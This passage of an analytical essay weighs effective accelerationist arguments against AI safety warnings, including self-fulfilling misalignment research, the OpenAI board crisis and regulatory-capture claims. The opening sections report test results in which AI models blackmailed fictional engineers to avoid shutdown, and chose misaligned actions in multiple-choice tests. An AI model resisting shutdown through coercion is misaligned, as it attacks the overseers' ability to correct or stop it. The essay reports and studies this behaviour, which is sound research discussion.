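All four models then received the same further training in conversation and safety. Afterwards, the model trained on the extra bad stories behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. The benefit of good stories also lasted. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on them made 9 percent misaligned choices, against 34 percent for the ordinary one. Many of the good stories describe an AI that considers doing something harmful and decides against it, so a text can discuss the danger openly and still help.

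These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the effects shrank in a larger model. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, and trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents, another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code by reinforcement learning. On the multiple-choice questions, the copies still differed in the expected direction, though by less. In most conversational tests, the good and bad documents had similar effects, and the copies trained on them did at least as well as the third. When the models acted as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average.

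Anthropic's experience supports Verdon more. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) look back at tests in which AI models blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. In a statement in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company says it believes the behaviour originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Anthropic can investigate its own models better than outsiders can, but the statement doesn't distinguish warnings about AI from films.

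The statement also describes a remedy, teaching Claude why the misaligned behaviour is wrong. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that training models on documents about the principles they were meant to follow substantially reduced this kind of misbehaviour. Developers choose their models' training data, so they can correct for pessimistic text without asking anyone to stop writing it.

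Turner himself calls self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. A commenter on his essay feared that people would use the idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against doomers. The safety community has mostly responded by testing the idea, sometimes half in jest. The blogger Scott Alexander was sceptical and joked that if the theory were true, a few thousand books about well-behaved AI would solve the problem. *Examples of self fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* records that he later gave Aaron Silverbook $5,000 to produce about five thousand such novels. Silverbook's team, Hyperstition, then supplied stories for some of Tice and colleagues' experiments.

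### Bank runs and bridges

Pessimism does harm in a bank run, which ends when depositors stop believing in it. But a bridge with cracked girders will fall whatever drivers believe, and an inspector who predicts the collapse can save lives by getting the bridge closed and repaired. The prediction then turns out false, and Merton noticed this opposite kind of prophecy too.

Some AI risks resemble bank runs, in that expecting the harm helps cause it. Companies and countries race partly because each expects the others to, and a war with machines that expected an attack would start in much the same way. But instrumental convergence, the central technical worry, depends less on what people expect. If a capable system has reason to avoid being switched off, it has that reason whether or not anyone has written about it. Tice and colleagues' filtered model, trained on almost no text about AI, still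 chose the misaligned action in 22 to 31 percent of cases, though the model was so weak that some of those choices were probably guesses.

Verdon partly accepts this. When Fridman suggested that fear can be a useful motivator, like a deadline, Verdon replied, "I think that anxiety is good." He added that urgency helps people make progress, and that if nobody were working on AI safety he would probably be in favour of it. So he thinks the world needs some people working on AI safety but currently has too many. That position is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with telling those people that AI will be safer if they stop thinking about its dangers.

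His charge fits fatalists better. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and also warns about AI, has called the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". An inspector who is sure the bridge will fall regardless may not bother to close it. Yudkowsky came close to fatalism in 2022, when he wrote that humanity would not solve the problem and should aim to "die with dignity". He has since campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, which suggests he has not given up.

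### Does physics favour a good future?

Verdon thinks optimism is accurate as well as useful, and his reasons come from thermodynamics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the 2022 founding document, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Life began through "dissipative adaptation", a process proposed by the physicist Jeremy England, in which matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings.
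2. The universe therefore exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy.
3. Copies of a living thing use more energy than one, so replication and evolution follow from the same principle.
4. Intelligence is a faster form of adaptation, because it finds patterns that lead to resources. Beyond some threshold it becomes conscious.
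5. Companies and states are larger organisms, and capitalism is the intelligence that directs resources to the useful ones.
6. Effective accelerationists should follow the "will of the universe" by helping civilization to grow and capture more energy.

The physics behind the second step is real but narrower than the conclusion. For a system in surroundings at temperature *T*, a result due to Gavin Crooks gives the probability of a path relative to its exact reverse:

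P(path) / P(reverse path) = e^(*Q*/*kT*)

Here *Q* is the heat released into the surroundings and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. A change that releases 10*kT* of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal, given the starting point of each. This explains why some changes are hard to undo. It doesn't rank possible futures by how much energy they use, because the likelihood of each future also depends on how easily the system can reach it. A sealed can of petrol can sit for years, even though the petrol would release a great deal of heat if it burned. The argument applies to capitalism only by analogy.

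Even if the physics were right, it wouldn't settle what people should do. A reader of the notes replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor may be right about the nitrogen cycle, but that isn't a reason to let her die. Verdon told Fridman that thermodynamics is like gravity, which people must obey whether or not they believe in it, but engineers obey gravity and still use what they know about it to keep bridges up.

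Verdon's argument from physics is also in tension with his argument about hyperstition. He told Hsu, "You don't actually have the power to stop progress", yet he thinks pessimism is dangerous enough to need a movement against it. He can reply that growth is only a statistical tendency, and that people who resist it will be left behind while others carry on. But then the tendency doesn't guarantee that any particular civilization, or humanity, will be among those that carry on.

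### Would it be bad if machines replaced people?

Hsu told Verdon that many doomers don't want humans to disappear, even if their successors are impressive. Verdon said he understood, since evolution selects for creatures that want their own kind to continue, but he thought people should look at it from outside. He predicted that humans who stay as they are will "progressively become low fitness and die out". Others, he said, will change their genes with AI's help or merge with machines, and some machines will have no ties to humanity at all. "I'm just at peace with all these paths happening," he said.

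Verdon doesn't want AI to kill anyone. He told Fridman that humans will most likely augment themselves with AI, as they already do with phones, and he told Hsu that he hopes for a "symbiotic outcome". He expects markets to keep AI aligned, because customers won't buy AI that fails to do what they want. Fridman objected that markets suffer from manipulation and poor information, and Verdon answered that this is why free speech matters. Free speech would help customers tell each other about faults they notice, but it wouldn't help them detect a system that behaves well until it no longer depends on them.

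Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz argue that Verdon would welcome an outcome they call doom. His hopes for symbiosis count against their claim, but his measure of progress supports it. He wants civilization to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by the energy they use, and he told Hsu that suffering isn't an objective quantity in physics. A galaxy full of machines and no people would rank far higher on that scale than ten billion happy people on one planet. Someone who accepts that measure wouldn't consider a forecast that AI will replace humanity pessimistic, so evidence for it wouldn't alarm them.

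Yudkowsky is not especially attached to biology either. He is a long-standing transhumanist who fears a successor that values nothing people would recognize as worthwhile, and that perhaps has no conscious experience at all. Verdon and bayeslord dismiss that last possibility in one line of the notes, claiming without evidence that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage. AI systems already outperform people at many difficult tasks, and nobody knows whether any of them is conscious.

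## Are warnings about AI a bid for status or power?

Effective accelerationists also say that people who warn about AI gain from doing so. They tend to treat three accusations as one: that these people gain status among their peers, that they or their allies gain political control, and that established AI companies use the warnings to obtain rules that keep competitors out (regulatory capture). Any one of these could be true without the others; for example, a company could exploit the warnings of someone who gains nothing from them.

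### What effective accelerationists allege

E/acc's founders talk mostly about power. In March 2023 Verdon, still anonymous, joined bayeslord, Marc Andreessen and Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, for a live audio discussion on Twitter. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, a volunteer's transcript, Verdon recalled that e/acc began by mocking EA, AI safety and a wider "hallmonitor complex" of people who want to control others' lives. He said decels "just want top down control", which they can have only if technology slows down. Andreessen compared them to communist professors who imagine they will be in charge after the revolution.

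Verdon was kinder to safety advocates later that month, when he told the musician Grimes that the AI safety movement "means well" but that "totalitarian oligopolists" wanted to co-opt it for regulatory capture, according to diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023). In Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*, Bayeslord recalled saying that there was nothing wrong with alignment work. He objected to people who use its vocabulary to seek power.

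Verdon made both versions of the charge on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said the doomer mindset was "maybe instrumental" to regulatory capture, and that political parties which favour central control were siding with the doomers because frightened people give up control more easily. He also said that effective altruism had turned out to be "the perfect cover to acquire tons of power, and capital". By 2026 he was mostly blaming people higher up. When Steve Hsu said on Manifold that most doomers mean well, Verdon agreed and said the problem was "probably their bosses". He called Dario Amodei a good person, but said Amodei fails to see that dishonest people could take over his company.

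The charge that warnings about AI are a bid for status comes mainly from Andreessen. In the Twitter discussion, he complained that "people who fight progress get the moral credit" and that self-denying morality "massively signals virtue". Verdon came closest to this charge when he said on Manifold that people in Berkeley's rationalist circles risk being "excommunicated" if they change their minds. But he was describing a fear of losing friends, which could keep someone loyal to a mistaken belief, rather than a desire for prestige.

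### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen worked out his version in June 2023 because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023). "Why AI Will Save the World" (Andreessen, 2023) borrows an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported Prohibition because they sincerely believed alcohol ruined lives, while bootleggers supported it because they profited from selling alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's analogy, the Baptists are people who truly fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if the government licensed a few companies and shut out start-ups and open-source developers. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), the essay describes the public mood as a "moral panic".

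The Baptists' sincerity doesn't matter much in this account, because Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually get the law they want. But he also writes that some of the Baptists are bootleggers themselves, since universities and think tanks pay them to be doomers. He explains the engineers who fear their own inventions differently, with a remark attributed to John von Neumann about Robert Oppenheimer's guilt over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin."

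His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that October was harsher. It calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder" and counts among the enemy's faults "luxury beliefs", opinions that supposedly raise the standing of the well-off while other people suffer the consequences. More recently, he called the core of AI doomerism "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money", in a post that Clarke quotes in *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*.

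### Did warning about AI bring prestige?

People warned about AI long before they were rewarded for it, which would be surprising if they did it for status. Alan Turing said in 1951 that machines would probably take control at some point. Yudkowsky spent the 2000s at a small non-profit, writing about a danger that most AI researchers considered silly. As late as 2015, Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

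Andreessen replied on Twitter that Lenin spent decades as a fringe writer whom hardly anyone read before he ruled Russia. "Beware of scribblers," he concluded. This is a fair warning about ideologies, since obscure people can be ambitious, but it is less useful as a theory of motive. If prominence and obscurity both count as signs of ambition, nothing warners do could count against the charge that they want status or power.

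Yudkowsky did gain the admiration of a small community, but whether an opinion brings status depends on the community. Saying that you would like to understand how AI systems work might make you popular in Berkeley. Grimes told Verdon and bayeslord that at parties elsewhere she kept meeting people who apologized at length before saying it, because they were afraid of seeming like doomers.

Von Neumann's remark about people confessing a sin to claim credit for it can also be checked. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, so all three could claim credit by warning about AI. Hinton and Bengio say that AI could destroy humanity, while LeCun considers the idea absurd. Vanity can explain this difference only if LeCun is less vain than the other two.

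### People who gave something up

Resignations are better evidence of motive, because people who resign can give up a lot. Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. His case is weaker evidence than people often suppose, because he was 75, Google had bought his company for $44 million a decade earlier, and he already had his field's highest honour. He gave up a job he might soon have left anyway, and he became much more famous. But he also had little need of more fame, and someone seeking it would be unlikely to say that he partly regretted his life's work.

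Daniel Kokotajlo risked much more. When he left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement not to criticize it. He refused, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' shares, so he kept his. He has since become well known for forecasting, which may have been some compensation, but few people would give up $1.7 million for a chance at that kind of recognition.

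These cases show that some people who warn about AI are sincere, but not that most are. Warnings can also pay very well. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose dramatic scenario Field used in the survey of experts, started an investment fund after publishing it, and by 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. Anthropic's founders became billionaires by building the technology they warn about. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, though large donors also have power.

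### Effective altruists and the OpenAI board

More evidence supports the charge about political control. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work on AI risk, granted OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said openly that it expected the partnership to matter more than the money. Anthropic's early investors included Jaan Tallinn, a long-standing funder of AI safety, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then effective altruism's richest donor and was later convicted of fraud. The trustees who can choose most of Anthropic's board have included the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy's money was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices.

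Effective altruists did seek power over AI, and got some. But someone who sincerely believed that AI might kill everyone would also want a seat on OpenAI's board, so we can't tell from this behaviour whether they were motivated by power or by sincere fear. We might be able to tell from a case where they had to choose between keeping power and acting on principle.

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the nearest thing to a bid for power. Four of the six board members dismissed Sam Altman, and two of the four, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Accelerationists took the dismissal as an attack. "No one will trust doomers ever again," Verdon wrote in a post that The Independent quotes. Andreessen posted "e/acc", which Lichtenberg (2023) read as an "I told you so". Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley lost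 their seats.

The board had said only that Altman was "not consistently candid" with it. A law firm commissioned by OpenAI's new board concluded in 2024 that he was fired because of a breakdown of trust, not worry about safety or the pace of development. The new board had some reason to prefer that conclusion, but Toner's own account also centres on Altman withholding information. She had reportedly told executives that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission, an alarming position for its employees. Her remark supports Verdon's complaint that a few people held a great deal of unaccountable power, but people trying to keep that power would not be willing to see the company destroyed.

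Verdon told Fridman in December that effective altruists were "literally controlling the board of OpenAI", but the two board members he presumably meant had already left.

### Do AI companies want the rules that safety advocates want?

Regulatory capture works through fixed costs. If complying with a law costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue spends all of it. An established company might therefore welcome a law that costs it money. If AI companies spread fear for this reason, we would expect them to support strict rules, particularly those that are hard on small competitors.

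Altman seemed to be seeking a cartel in May 2023, when he asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. But Time reported the next month that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI law, and in 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". That looks more like a company saying what suited it at the time than a long campaign for a cartel.

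California's SB 1047 was a clearer test of the capture theory. The 2024 bill would have made developers take precautions against catastrophe with models that cost more than $100 million to train. Hinton and Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. If the capture theory were right, the big companies should have sided with the people warning of catastrophe. Most did not, though Anthropic said after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who ran xAI, said California should probably pass it.

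Andreessen's side had a decent reply. Many start-ups build on models that larger companies release for anyone to download. If the law makes those companies liable for what strangers do with a model, they may stop releasing them, which would hurt start-ups despite their exemption from the law. This is a good reason to be careful about liability for open models, but it concerns the law's side effects and applies whatever the motives of the bill's supporters.

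The charge fits Anthropic better than any other company. Jack Clark, one of its founders, published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", which compared humanity to a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only a pile of clothes, but Clark wrote that people who look closely at AI find real creatures. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a frenzy of state laws that hurt start-ups.

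Amodei answered that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. He also pointed to SB 53, a California transparency law that the company had supported, which exempts developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements. That exemption makes the law a poor tool for crushing start-ups. The law could still help Anthropic, which already published much of what it requires, against large rivals that didn't. A reputation for caution is also valuable to a company that sells AI to banks and hospitals. Anthropic's interests and its stated fears both gave it reason to support the law, so its support is weak evidence about its motive.

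### What the accelerationists stand to gain

Sacks is a venture capitalist, and the New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still held hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI. He denied any conflict of interest. Andreessen sat on Meta's board when he wrote about bootleggers, and his firm has invested in OpenAI, xAI and the French developer Mistral. Light regulation would help nearly all of these companies, including the established ones that Andreessen says want more regulation.

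Verdon has a more specific interest, since his company, Extropic, designs chips for AI. It had raised $14.1 million by December 2023. In the Twitter discussion that March, he warned that effective altruists would look for weak points in the supply of chips and regulate them, and said he wanted "completely different substrates" that don't depend on that supply. Extropic was developing that kind of product, but his listeners did not know he had a company. He has been more open since. On Manifold, he promoted physics-based computing as the next boom and added, "Obviously, I'm biased here."

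Accelerationists have also sought political power, with more success lately than their opponents. Leading the Future, a political fund that Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman helped start in August 2025, said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety bill. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. In The Last Invention's *The Accelerationists* (2025), a host credits Verdon with ideas that the president and vice-president have embraced. Verdon told John Greer that he had set out to stop over-regulation of AI, "and we won, right? At least for now."

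He told Hsu that accelerationists who build useful things will receive "capital, whatever, status" and are more likely to pass on their genes, while a doomer in a bunker drops out of the gene pool. If he is right, believing in AI doom is a poor way to seek status.

Dismissing the accelerationists' arguments because of their investments would be the same genetic fallacy they commit against doomers. But a reader who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of its revenue should also discount Andreessen's reassurances because of his investments.

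### Verdon against Leahy

In early 2024 Verdon debated Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, for nearly three hours. Leahy argued for firm limits on dangerous technology and pressed Verdon on whether society should ever ban anything, such as leaded petrol or publishing fighter jet designs. Verdon argued for competition and a balance of power rather than central control. They agreed on a surprising amount, including that institutions have become too rigid. Mowshowitz, who took detailed notes, thought that all three of them had remarkably similar models of the world.

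Mowshowitz complained that Verdon kept changing his position. Sometimes Verdon discussed how much regulation was too much, and at other times he made a far stronger claim, sometimes while insisting that he meant only the modest one. Mowshowitz said he would happily work with the Verdon who made the modest argument, but called the one who posts on Twitter a lying troll. The accusation that AI warnings are a bid for power shifts in the same way. It can mean that well-meaning people may end up serving a power grab, which is hard to deny, or that "decels just want control", which is a different claim that needs its own evidence.

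Leahy also said that society ultimately limits competition by force. Verdon later accused him on Twitter of calling for violence. Mowshowitz thought the remark was a tactical mistake but plainly not a threat, and noted that Verdon had not treated it as one at the time. Leahy was describing how all law works, including the property law that Verdon's markets need. But the remark does help Verdon's argument in one respect, because enforcing a ban on advanced AI would require giving someone a lot of power.

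### Safety as a cover for control

Verdon's strongest argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He told Fridman that safety is "the perfect cover for centralization of power", because no amount of control is ever enough. Even a system that is 99.9999 percent safe could be made safer, and that can always be used to justify more surveillance. He also told Hsu that centralized power attracts self-interested people. If so, the good character of whoever holds it first is little protection.

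Some arguments about extinction are open to this abuse. Suppose someone considers extinction a thousand times as bad as a global tyranny. For that person, cutting the risk of extinction from 0.1 to 0.01 percent, a reduction of 0.09 percentage points, would justify raising the risk of tyranny by up to 90 points.

Verdon also said that safety proponents have proposed a "global panopticon". He probably meant a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which bayeslord had discussed on Twitter. Bostrom asked how civilization could survive if some future invention let almost anyone destroy it, and described a world in which everyone wears a device that watches them. The paper understandably frightened people, but Bostrom presented this surveillance as something survival might require in that situation, acknowledged its dangers, and did not propose it as a policy for today.

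Safety advocates have long taken the problem seriously. The 2008 book that contains Yudkowsky's chapter on biases also includes a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan, who warned that fear of catastrophe could become a rationale for totalitarian government. Bostrom and Toby Ord both count permanent global tyranny as an existential catastrophe in its own right. Someone who considers such a tyranny as bad as extinction would accept only a 0.09-point increase in the example above, and the argument for endless nines mostly disappears.

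The strength of the objection depends on the proposal. Laws like SB 53, which protect employees who report dangers and make large developers publish their safety plans, give the state little new control and make companies easier to watch. The objection is stronger against a treaty to halt frontier AI. The treaty's supporters say inspectors could concentrate on a few huge data centres and leave hobbyists alone. That may work at first, but if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a system that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 400 in five years, and inspectors will have to check many more buildings.

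Leaving AI unregulated can also centralize power. Training the most capable models costs so much that only a few companies can do it, and they reached that position without a licensing law to protect them.
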